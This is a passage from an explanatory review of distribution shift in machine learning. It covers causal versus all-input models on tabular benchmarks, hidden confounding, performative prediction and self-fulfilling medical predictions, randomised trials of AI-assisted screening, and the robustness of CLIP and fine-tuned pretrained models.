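
| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
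|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | 0 |

The models included ensembles of decision trees, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for robustness, such as group DRO. Eight tasks had enough training environments for causal methods, including IRM and risk extrapolation. Nastl and Hardt tried 50 settings for each method and chose among them by accuracy in the training environments. The main results required training about 42,000 models.

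On all 16 tasks, models with all the inputs had the highest accuracy both in and out of distribution, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal inputs also did at least as well as models with the causal ones on every task. The size of the differences varied by task. Nastl and Hardt's chart for diabetes spans out-of-distribution accuracies from about 82.5% to 83.5%, so the choice of inputs changed accuracy by at most about one point, while the chart for income spans about 60% to 80%.

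Nastl and Hardt also tested whether models with only causal inputs lose less accuracy under the shift, even if they start from a lower level. They measured the shift gap, which is OOD accuracy minus in-distribution accuracy. A model that falls from 87% to 83% has a gap of −4 points, and a gap closer to zero is better. Gaps ranged from about −5 to −4 points on the diabetes task and from about −8 to −2 on income. Models with all the inputs lost significantly less accuracy than models with only causal inputs on seven of the 16 tasks. Between models with all the inputs and models with the arguably causal inputs, the gap showed no detectable difference on 15 tasks.

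Like other measures of stability, the shift gap means little unless accuracy is considered too. Models with causal inputs had a clearly better gap only on hospital mortality, where they simply predicted the more common outcome.

Models with causal inputs essentially did so on seven of the 16 tasks. The comparison with the strictly causal set therefore partly measures the effect of having much less information. A model can't learn much about who will die in hospital from five of 7,491 inputs. The arguably causal set is a fairer test, and it gave no advantage either.

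Adding anti-causal inputs (effects of the outcome) to the causal ones improved out-of-distribution accuracy on all five tasks that had them, even though anti-causal inputs should be fragile, since a new environment can change how the outcome affects them. Models that used only anti-causal inputs did extremely badly in the new environment on two of the five tasks.

The causal training methods did not outperform standard models with arguably causal inputs on any of the eight tasks. Their accuracy usually fell between what standard models achieved with the causal inputs and with the arguably causal inputs. On three tasks, IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a standard model using one of these two sets of inputs. The same was true of risk extrapolation on four tasks. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found similar causal information by themselves, or may simply have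 had little predictive power.

Algorithms that search data for causes rarely returned any. Invariant causal prediction returned at least one cause in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers a causal graph from statistical independences, did so in four of 14. For unemployment, PC selected two features as causes: a person's occupation, which is plausible, and how many weeks they had worked in the past year, which is more likely a result of being unemployed. For diabetes, it selected high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt had classified as an effect.

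The researchers must have misclassified some inputs, so they trained another 468,000 models for additional results and checks. They moved single inputs in and out of the causal sets, and tried 500 random subsets of the inputs on each of 14 tasks. The only exceptions came from predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, where leaving out the skill the question tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy at new schools. That skill is plainly a cause of whether the student gets the answer right, so this exception doesn't favour causal inputs.

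### Why the theory can still be right

In theory, a model based on all the direct causes has the lowest worst-case error when outside interventions can change the inputs by any amount. This assumes that the data include all those causes and that the way they produce the outcome stays the same. Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory" and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. They argue that supporters of causal methods bear the burden of proof and should provide real datasets where the methods succeed.

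They also doubt that causal relationships are as stable as the theory requires. Smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California, and social scientists expect such variation.

They suggest that ordinary training may succeed because environments contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. The best prediction for each kind of person is then the same everywhere, so a model that comes close to it in one environment will also come close in the others. This requires the proportions to depend only on the inputs. If a disease becomes more common among people with identical inputs, the best prediction for them can change.

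Ten of the 16 tasks come from national surveys, in which people in the old and new environments answer much the same questions. These data may not include any change comparable to a new scanner or a hospital with different routines. Nastl and Hardt point to one promising case in which the way data were recorded did change. Models trained on an American hospital's records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate when the hospital switched to a new information system in 2008. Their performance held up surprisingly well if experts first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. Nastl and Hardt say this may support causal modelling if the groups reflect causal relationships, though the benefit could equally come from consistent measurement.

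### Hidden causes and useful proxies

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) traces the result to unrecorded confounders. If a hidden variable affects both the inputs and the outcome, and is more common in some environments than in others, all four distributions described at the start can change together. The relation between the recorded causes and the outcome then becomes unstable, and an input that isn't a cause can improve predictions because it carries information about the hidden variable.

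Suppose a patient's recovery score equals 100, plus 5 times the dose of a drug, minus 15 times the severity of the illness. Severity isn't in the records. For simplicity, all patients in one hospital are equally ill, and doctors vary the dose only slightly around the hospital's average:

| | Severity | Average dose | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 2 | 2 | 80 |
| Hospital B | 4 | 4 | 60 |
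| Hospital C | 6 | 6 | 40 |
| New hospital | 8 | 8 | 20 |

A model trained on the pooled data from A, B and C learns that the score falls by about 10 for each extra unit of the drug. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses in the combined data. The model gets the direction of the drug's effect wrong, but it predicts the correct average score of 20 in the new hospital. A model with the drug's true effect but no information about severity would have to use the training average of 4 for severity, and would predict 80.

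The wrong model predicts better here because dose is a good proxy for severity. If the new hospital gave a dose of 8 to patients with a severity of 2, their real score would be 110, but the pooled model would still predict 20. A blood test that tracks severity would solve both problems, even if it has no effect on recovery, because the model could then separate the drug's benefit from the illness's harm.

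Reddy and colleagues simulated a similar case. Ordinary training on the single recorded input learned a trend with the wrong sign, as did IRM, risk extrapolation and group DRO. When the model also received summary statistics for each environment, such as the average input, it recovered the right sign. Adding an input that was informative about the hidden variable improved its predictions further. The paper proves that generalising well under such shifts requires learning relationships specific to each environment as well as stable ones. It also reports that hidden confounding is common in real tabular benchmarks, and that models that learned more of the environment-specific relationships tended to be more accurate both in and out of distribution.

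This is a good explanation of how non-causal inputs can help without any fault in causal theory. But the best advice for someone choosing inputs for such a table is still to use everything informative. The explanation also shows that this advice depends on proxies staying reliable. A blood test stops being a good proxy if the new hospital's laboratory calibrates it differently. The scanner marker was also a proxy, for the staff's judgement of who was ill, and it failed when their routine changed.

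### Can the benchmarks reveal a shortcut?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks cannot test whether these methods beat ordinary training. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious correlations. They show that when these conditions hold, accuracy on the line (the strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy) disappears.

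The original scanner example shows how a benchmark can miss a shortcut. Suppose three models follow the marker for none, half or all of their patients, chosen at random, and the sign for the rest. The table gives their accuracy in the training hospital and in two possible new ones:

| Share of patients for whom the model follows the marker | Training hospital | New hospital, marker right 85% of the time | New hospital, marker right 10% of the time |
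|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 85% | 82.5% | 45% |
| All | 90% | 85% | 10% |

The models keep their ranking in the first new hospital, so a researcher would see accuracy on the line even though the best model relies entirely on a shortcut. The ranking reverses only in the second hospital. A benchmark made of shifts like the first would favour ordinary training and would not reveal that the ranking can reverse.

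Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading out-of-distribution datasets and found that most show "accuracy on the line", meaning that models with higher accuracy in distribution also tend to have higher accuracy out of distribution. They list the few datasets suitable for testing whether models rely on shortcuts, and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build more.

The criticism is logically sound, even if it could seem like a way to dismiss any dataset on which ordinary training wins. If a shift that exposes shortcuts makes the line disappear, a dataset that still shows the line doesn't contain such a shift. But the audit can't establish that these datasets are unrepresentative. They may be unsuitable for detecting shortcuts and still fairly represent the changes most models encounter, in which case ordinary training is usually the right choice.

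*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between benchmarks. Datasets such as Colored MNIST and Waterbirds have a simple spurious signal that shifts strongly, which favours methods that use group information. The shifts in DomainBed are often subtler and involve many features, so the conditions under which these methods work are less likely to hold.

Even with a simple signal, the gain over ordinary training can be small. In the paper's version of Colored MNIST with 500 training images, IRM reached an OOD accuracy of 72.0%, ordinary training 69.0%, and a network given only grey images 82.0%. Both IRM and ordinary training had standard deviations above two points across five runs, so the difference between them is uncertain. With 2,000 images, IRM reached 91.0%, ordinary training 90.0%, and the grey-image network 93.0%.

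The choice of training environments can also matter a great deal. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports an experiment that added another environment to Colored MNIST. Accuracy in the worst environment stayed far below the median if colour correlated with the label in the same direction as in most of the other environments. The gap was much smaller if the correlation was reversed, as it was in the hardest environment. One training hospital with reversed routines may therefore be more useful than several similar ones.

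### Failures hidden inside an average

A dataset can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain subsets in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. OODSelect, a method presented at NeurIPS 2025, searches OOD test sets for such subsets. Some of those it found contained more than half of the OOD data.

This establishes that a rising line for a whole test set doesn't guarantee that better models are better for everyone in it. If the subset consists of a recognisable group of patients, a hospital would want to know. However, the size of such a subset says little about how often shortcuts cause failures, because the search looks for failures. Consider two models and 1,000 OOD images:

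| | Images |
|---|---|
| Both models right | 500 |
| Only model A right | 200 |
| Only model B right | 100 |
| Both models wrong | 200 |

Model A is right for 700 of 1,000 test images and model B for 600. Removing the 200 images that only A gets right leaves 800 on which B is more accurate, by 75% to 62.5%. The weaker model therefore does better on 80% of the test set, although nothing in the example involves a shortcut. With many models, chance becomes a less likely explanation, and researchers can check that the reversal is real within a subset by testing models that played no part in choosing it. To estimate how common such reversals are, they would have to define the subsets before looking at the results.

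Sanyal and colleagues show that the line can also reverse when training data contain wrong labels and nuisance features, which are inputs that carry no useful information about the outcome. Real datasets often have both, so developers can't assume that accuracy on the line will hold. A falling line also doesn't prove that a model relies on a shortcut like the scanner marker. However, the result doesn't explain why the line rises on so many benchmarks.

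### How large does the shift have to be?

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where one can calculate when dropping inputs helps. An outcome equals the sum of two causes plus noise, and each of two symptoms equals the outcome plus its own noise. Each noise term has a variance of 1. A model therefore has three equally good estimates of the outcome, one from the causes together and one from each symptom. Averaging all three gives a squared error of 1/3, averaging two gives 1/2, and using the causes alone gives 1.

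In the new environment, both causes and one of the symptoms shift upward by t. The shift in the causes does no harm, because the outcome moves with them. The shifted symptom is now too high by t, which moves the average of the three estimates by t/3 and adds t²/9 to the squared error:

| Shift t | All inputs | Causes and the unshifted symptom | Causes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
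| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 4.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Dropping the shifted symptom helps once t exceeds about 1.2. Dropping both symptoms is better than keeping both only when t exceeds about 2.4, and it is never the best choice, because the second symptom remains reliable. A developer who can tell which effects will stay stable therefore doesn't need to restrict the model to causes.

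Training data may not reveal this. Suppose the developer has two training environments that differ only in the first cause. Every set of inputs that includes this cause then looks stable, so IRM, risk extrapolation and group DRO all give the same model as ordinary training. Invariant causal prediction reports only the first cause. A model that uses this cause alone misses the shift in the other one and has an error of 2 + t², which is higher at every value of t than the error of a model that uses all the inputs. A model built on only some of the causes can therefore be fragile even when a model built on all of them is not. This may also have affected the short causal lists in Nastl and Hardt's study.

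Kostin and colleagues then ask how much a few labelled cases from the new environment would help. Their procedure trains candidate models on different sets of inputs from the old data, and uses the new cases to discard the candidates that perform badly. It also compares the candidates with a model trained only on the new cases, so that using the old data can't give a much worse result than ignoring it. To choose between two candidates, the procedure needs roughly 1/Δ new cases, where Δ is the difference between their errors in the new environment. The researchers prove that no algorithm can reliably do much better.

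In the example, Δ is 0.83 at a shift of 3, so a handful of labelled cases is enough. At a shift of 1.2, Δ is about 0.007, and the developer would need about 150 cases, up to a constant factor, but a wrong choice then does little harm. Medium shifts are harder. In simulations with only four labelled cases, the procedure did worse at these shifts than the best stable model, and with eight it came closer.

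They also tested the procedure on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a controllable lamp, polarising filters and light sensors, whose causal structure is known. The training data came from three settings with 10,000 measurements each, and the test data came from an intervention that shifts the data strongly. Ordinary training on the pooled data had the largest error of all the methods, including anchor regression and invariant causal prediction, while the new procedure achieved a low error with few labelled cases. Causal methods therefore beat ordinary training on physical measurements in this test, although the experimenters chose a strong intervention in a well-understood device.

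In the same study, invariant causal prediction rejected every set of inputs when applied to data on the activity of ten genes, probably because many hidden variables affect the genes. The researchers had to fall back on using all 512 possible subsets, which requires no causal knowledge.

A less artificial success comes from medical data. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) used records of 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases in America, Europe and China. They predicted circulatory failure up to eight hours ahead, acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, and the blood levels of two related substances. They tried both anchor regression and their own variant, which applies the anchor-regression penalty to ensembles of decision trees. They held back the three most unusual databases for testing,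 including one from a children's hospital.

The penalty improved out-of-distribution performance, and the gains were largest for the most dissimilar databases. Both methods keep the non-causal inputs, so they restrict the model less than using causes alone would. The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover the decision-tree version, which has only empirical support.

Londschien and colleagues also found that the value of outside data depends on how much local data a hospital has. A hospital with very little should use the outside model unchanged, while one with more should refit that model on its own patients. Once a hospital has enough local data, the outside data add nothing.

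The size of the shift may determine whether a restriction helps, which would reconcile these results. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal inputs gave the best accuracy only when the shift was strong. Zhang and colleagues saw gains only with strong spurious correlations, and anchor regression helped most in the least familiar hospitals.

A developer rarely knows how large the next shift will be, but can ask how likely a large shift would have to be for dropping some inputs to lower the expected error. In Kostin and colleagues' example, suppose the shift will be either 0 or 6. Using all the inputs then has an expected error of 0.33 plus 4 times the probability of the large shift. Dropping the unstable symptom has a lower expected error than this if that probability is above about 4%, and using only causes does if it is above about 17%. Causal inputs won on none of Nastl and Hardt's 16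 tasks. Those tasks are not a random sample of real deployments, but even if they were, zero out of 16 would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with causal inputs winning in up to about 17% of deployments.

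## What happens when people act on the predictions?

A model's data can change because of outside factors, such as a new scanner or an older group of patients, and also because people act on the model's predictions. If a hospital withholds a treatment from patients with a low predicted chance of survival, fewer of them may survive. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) therefore treats deployment as a causal intervention. Past data predate that intervention, so a model can fit them accurately and still do harm in use.

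### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several American institutions trained models to estimate a pneumonia patient's chance of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. One method learned readable rules, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of these rules linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death.

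The asthmatic patients in the data really did die less often than the others. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) reports that the project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but thought that asthmatic patients probably sought help sooner and often went straight to intensive care. This care more than offset the added risk from asthma. If hospitals had used the prediction for triage, they might have sent these patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

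As with the scanner marker, testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They knew ways to correct a neural network for asthma too, but couldn't tell what else it had learned. The network might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low-risk because doctors treated them aggressively.

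Caruana and colleagues later trained a more transparent model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352, where its AUC was 0.857. The model adds up a separate risk curve for each input, plus a few curves for pairs of inputs. It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care.

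An expert can delete such a curve or redraw it, but the data don't show how high the redrawn curve should be. Caruana warns that removing asthma from the inputs doesn't solve the problem either. Wheezing, for instance, was also an input and could carry some of the same information. He adds that the original prediction would suit an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care, and is wrong only for deciding who gets that care.

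### Three different questions

Invented figures can show what the insurer and the hospital each need to know. Doctors send 950 of 1,000 asthmatic patients with pneumonia to intensive care, where 38 die (4%). They give the other 50 ordinary care, and 12 die (24%). Suppose the two groups were equally ill at the start. Let Y be death, X what the doctors know about the patient, and Y[a] the outcome if doctors choose treatment a.

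| Question | Notation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many such patients die under current practice? | P(Y \| X) | 5% |
| How many would die under a given treatment? | P(Y[a] \| X) | 4% with intensive care, 24% with ordinary care |
| Would a patient who survived intensive care have died with ordinary care? | P(Y[ordinary] \| X, intensive care, survived) | A chance of 21% to 25% |

The insurer needs the 5%, but a doctor deciding where to send a patient needs the 4% and the 24%. If another hospital sent only half its asthmatic patients to intensive care, their overall death rate would be 14%, but the rates under each treatment would stay the same. A model that predicts outcomes under each treatment can therefore remain correct when treatment policy changes.

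We can't calculate the exact probability that a patient who survived with intensive care would have died with ordinary care, but we can calculate a range. Out of 100 similar patients, 24 would die with ordinary care and 4 with intensive care, so intensive care saves at least 20. It saves 24 if the 4 who die with intensive care would all have lived with ordinary care. Since 96 patients survive with intensive care, the probability is between 20/96 and 24/96.

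*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates ranges of this kind for sequences of decisions, such as the doses a sepsis patient receives. The ranges also allow for errors in the estimated probabilities. Without further assumptions about how outcomes respond to treatment, they are often very wide, sometimes from 0 to 1. These counterfactual questions matter when a hospital reviews a death, but the hospital can choose treatments for future patients without answering them.

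### Predicting outcomes under a treatment

Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, developed a method for estimating P(Y[a] | X) from ordinary records. Their model predicts how a measurement, such as a patient's lung capacity, will develop under a chosen sequence of treatments. It uses a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole curves and so can use measurements taken at irregular times. An ordinary model of the same form averages over the treatments doctors usually give next, while the counterfactual model separates the effect of treatment from how doctors choose it.

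This works only under certain assumptions:

- A patient's recorded outcome is the one that the recorded treatment would produce if doctors chose it deliberately.
- The records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the later outcome (no unmeasured confounding).
- The timing of measurements carries no extra information about the values measured.

The timing assumption can easily fail in hospitals, because doctors order tests when they are worried. Subbaswamy and Saria, in *Proactively Addressing Failures to Engineer Reliable Machine Learning Systems*, describe a model that predicted an adverse event from laboratory results. Trained on data from 2011 to 2013, it performed very well in 2014, but its performance fell sharply in 2015 because it relied on when doctors ordered lactate tests, and their ordering habits had changed.

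Estimates of this kind also require that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment, or the model has to extrapolate. The pneumonia project faced this problem. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used data on hospital patients to help doctors choose between hospital and home, but those records can't directly show how the same people would have fared at home. The project's clinical group particularly wanted to avoid sending home anyone who needed a hospital bed, according to *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995).

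To test their method, Schulam and Saria simulated patients over 24 hours. A treatment raised a health measurement for two hours, and the models had to predict at hour 12 who would deteriorate without further treatment. They trained each model separately on data from three treatment policies, A, B and C, and tested every version on the same patients. Only policy C violated the method's assumptions.

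| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary model | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.806 |
| AUC, counterfactual model | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.829 |
| Average change in risk score from A, ordinary model | 0 | 0.083 | 0.162 |
| Average change in risk score from A, counterfactual model | 0 | 0.001 | 0.128 |

When the assumptions held, the counterfactual model gave almost the same scores whichever policy had produced its training data. Under policy C, it still had a higher AUC than the ordinary model, but its ranking of patients changed even more than the ordinary model's. In real records, nobody can test statistically whether the assumptions hold.

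Schulam and Saria also applied the method to 428 intensive-care patients, predicting how dialysis would affect creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Modelling the treatments made predictions of recorded creatinine levels somewhat more accurate. The predictions for treatments that patients did not receive looked plausible, but the researchers could not check them without an experiment.

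### Accurate models that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that measuring a model's accuracy after deployment can fail to reveal that the model is harmful. In the paper's example, a hospital wants to spare people with end-stage cancer unnecessary side effects, so it gives radiotherapy only to those with a good predicted chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, but radiotherapy works better on such tumours. The policy therefore withdraws radiotherapy from the people who benefit from it.

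Suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with it and 20% without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model predicts 60% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for those with fast-growing ones.

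| Who receives radiotherapy | Survivors, slow tumours | Survivors, fast tumours | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (old policy) | 300 | 200 | 0.60 |
| Slow tumours only (model's policy) | 300 | 100 | 0.71 |
| Fast tumours only | 300 | 200 | 0.60 |

Under the model's policy, 100 more patients die, and the AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of non-survivors who had fast ones. Both shares were 60% under the old policy, and they are 75% and 67% under the new one.

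A useful model can also appear to get worse. If doctors start giving an effective drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, those people will have fewer heart attacks, and the model will be less able to distinguish them from everyone else. In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) point out that many systems are meant to invalidate their own predictions in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this possibility could change how we interpret the low AUC in the University of Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model. This effect could explain the low AUC only if staff acted on the predictions and patients benefited.

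In the simple case that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a change in AUC indicates whether deployment helped, if we know who was treated before. Suppose that after deployment doctors treat only high-risk patients, and the AUC falls. If they previously treated nobody, the model has helped, because high-risk patients now do better. If they previously treated everyone, it has done harm, because low-risk patients have lost an effective treatment. The analysis covers one yes-or-no feature and assumes that nothing else changed, so a real hospital would need more than the change in AUC and its previous treatment policy to tell whether the model helped.

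Checking calibration would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40% survival for fast tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive. But good calibration after deployment isn't necessarily reassuring. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, in every group, doctors treat patients as before or the treatment doesn't affect the outcome. They conclude that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions.

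That conclusion is too strong when a treatment has other drawbacks. If the hospital gave radiotherapy only to patients with fast tumours, survival would stay at 60% and 40% and the model would remain calibrated, but 500 people would avoid the side effects.

### Retraining on the model's own effects

Perdomo and colleagues gave this feedback a general theory in 2020, called performative prediction. In this theory, the data distribution depends on the deployed model θ and becomes D(θ), so the error that matters is

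Risk(θ, D(θ)),

the model's average error on the data that its own deployment produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied that if outcomes respond continuously to predictions, at least one prediction will come true even after publication.

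Traffic forecasts can change the journey times they predict. Suppose an app predicts that a journey will take p minutes, and drivers respond by choosing or avoiding the road, so that the journey takes 45 − p/2 minutes. A forecast of 30 minutes comes true. If the app first predicts 20 minutes, the journey takes 35. If it then predicts 35, the journey takes 27.5 minutes, and the next one takes 31.25. Each update halves the distance from 30. But if drivers respond three times as strongly, so that the journey takes 75 − 1.5p minutes, starting at 20 gives 45 minutes and then 7.5, moving further from 30 each time.

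Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if ε < γ/β. ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β measures how strongly the loss's slope responds to the data. In the traffic example, with half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1, while ε is 0.5 in the stable case and 1.5 in the unstable one.

A model at such a resting point is called performatively stable, which means retraining on the data it produces gives no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital might notice the poor calibration and retrain. The new model would predict 20% survival for fast tumours, doctors would continue to withhold treatment, and 20% would survive. The model would be perfectly calibrated, but the hospital would have no new data on how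 such patients respond to radiotherapy.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce error: learning the existing pattern and steering people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. The radiotherapy policy does the second. The average squared error of a calibrated model falls from 0.24 under the old policy to 0.20 under the new one, because the deaths of untreated patients are easier to predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. Developers can instead choose a loss that also rewards good outcomes, as *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) notes. They then have to learn how people respond to the model, and existing methods for this need strong assumptions.

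### Testing the decision as well as the prediction

A randomised trial can measure the effect of deployment directly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a random subset of caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Randomisation balances unrecorded differences on average, so the result doesn't depend on the records containing every confounder. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment gives weaker evidence, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

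A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested the use of AI predictions in breast cancer screening. Gommers and colleagues published the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Interim results also showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to the news service ecancer (2026).

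This is much stronger evidence for deployment than an AUC on old images, because it includes what radiologists did with the AI's output. The AI's effect on patients' health is less certain. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. If these and the cancers found at screening make up the total, the percentages imply that screening with AI found about 29% more cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and detection rates alone can't show how many lives earlier diagnosis will save.

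The result also depends on what the trial compared. A clinic where one radiologist reads each mammogram might gain more or less from the AI than a clinic where two do. A clinic's scanners, patients and software version may differ from those in Sweden, and its radiologists may trust the AI more or override it more often.

The radiotherapy example shows how much the effect of a model's policy can depend on the previous policy and the mix of patients. A trial at the original hospital would find 100 fewer survivors per 1,000 patients under the model's policy. At a hospital where only 200 of every 1,000 patients had fast tumours, there would be 40 fewer. At one that had never offered radiotherapy, the policy would not reduce survival, because it would only add radiotherapy for patients with slow tumours, whose survival it doesn't affect. Doctors could work out the effect at their own hospital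 from the first trial only if the trial reported survival by tumour type and treatment, and radiotherapy worked equally well at their hospital.

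## How robust are large pretrained models?

The training methods described earlier need extra information, such as several environments or a causal graph. Developers of large models usually rely on broad data instead. They pretrain a network on a large collection of text or images, then use it directly or fine-tune it (train it further on data for one task). If the collection covers many cameras, drawing styles and ways of phrasing a question, a change in any of these may do little harm. Pretraining does help with many such changes, but it often leaves shortcuts in place. The best models of late 2026 still fail some simple questions while solving close variants of them.

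### Why did CLIP hold up better?

The first striking success was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. Most earlier image classifiers, trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later test set built to reproduce the original. CLIP lost only 6 points, and also lost much less than earlier models on many other shifted test sets.

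Researchers account for accuracy on the line by measuring effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy after the shift minus the accuracy that the usual trend predicts. If classifiers with 75% accuracy on ImageNet usually score 63% on ImageNetV2, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the amount of training data, its diversity, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the training objective, which matches images to captions. To isolate the effect of captions, they found the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained some models on the captions and others on class labels, using the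 same images. Training on captions did not improve effective robustness.

The amount of data didn't explain the gain either, since earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues concluded that the diversity of the images accounted for almost all of the gain. Adding sources doesn't always help, though. *Quality Not Quantity*, a 2022 paper, examines how the choice and combination of data sources affect CLIP's robustness.

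### Familiar cases or broader relationships?

Diverse training data could make a network more robust in two ways. It may simply include more of the kinds of images the network is later tested on. Sketches are a shift for a network trained only on photographs, but the training data of a network trained on the web probably includes many sketches. Alternatively, variety may teach a network relationships that also hold for kinds of images absent from its training data. A hospital with an unusual new scanner would benefit only if the network had learned such relationships.

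*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) seemed to support the second explanation. Models trained without images that closely resembled the test images lost little accuracy. But removing near copies of the test sketches leaves all the other sketches in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 11 million, were renditions, a category that includes sketches, paintings and cartoons.

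They therefore trained a classifier to separate renditions from natural images, and used it to build a training set of 57 million natural images. The table compares CLIP models trained on this set and on two others of the same size:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
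| Random images from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Familiarity thus explains much of CLIP's success on renditions. The network did transfer some of what it learned from natural images, since 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of classes. Networks that had seen more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The study covers only one kind of shift and models far smaller than today's, but the relative loss hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images.

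### Why fine-tuning can bring shortcuts back

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes two reasons a fine-tuned model may fail. The inputs may be unlike any in its fine-tuning data, such as photographs taken at night when it was fine-tuned on daytime ones. Or the inputs may be of familiar kinds, but the fine-tuning data contain a misleading correlation, for example because most cats were photographed indoors and most dogs outdoors. The paper's rule of thumb is that pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs but not with misleading correlations.

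They prove a version of this for logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an input measuring darkness is zero in every daytime photograph. Fine-tuning on those photographs never changes its weight, so the model keeps whatever pretraining taught it about darkness. The scanner marker, however, varies throughout the training hospital's images. If fine-tuning continues until the error is as low as possible, the marker's weight ends up the same regardless of what pretraining set it to.

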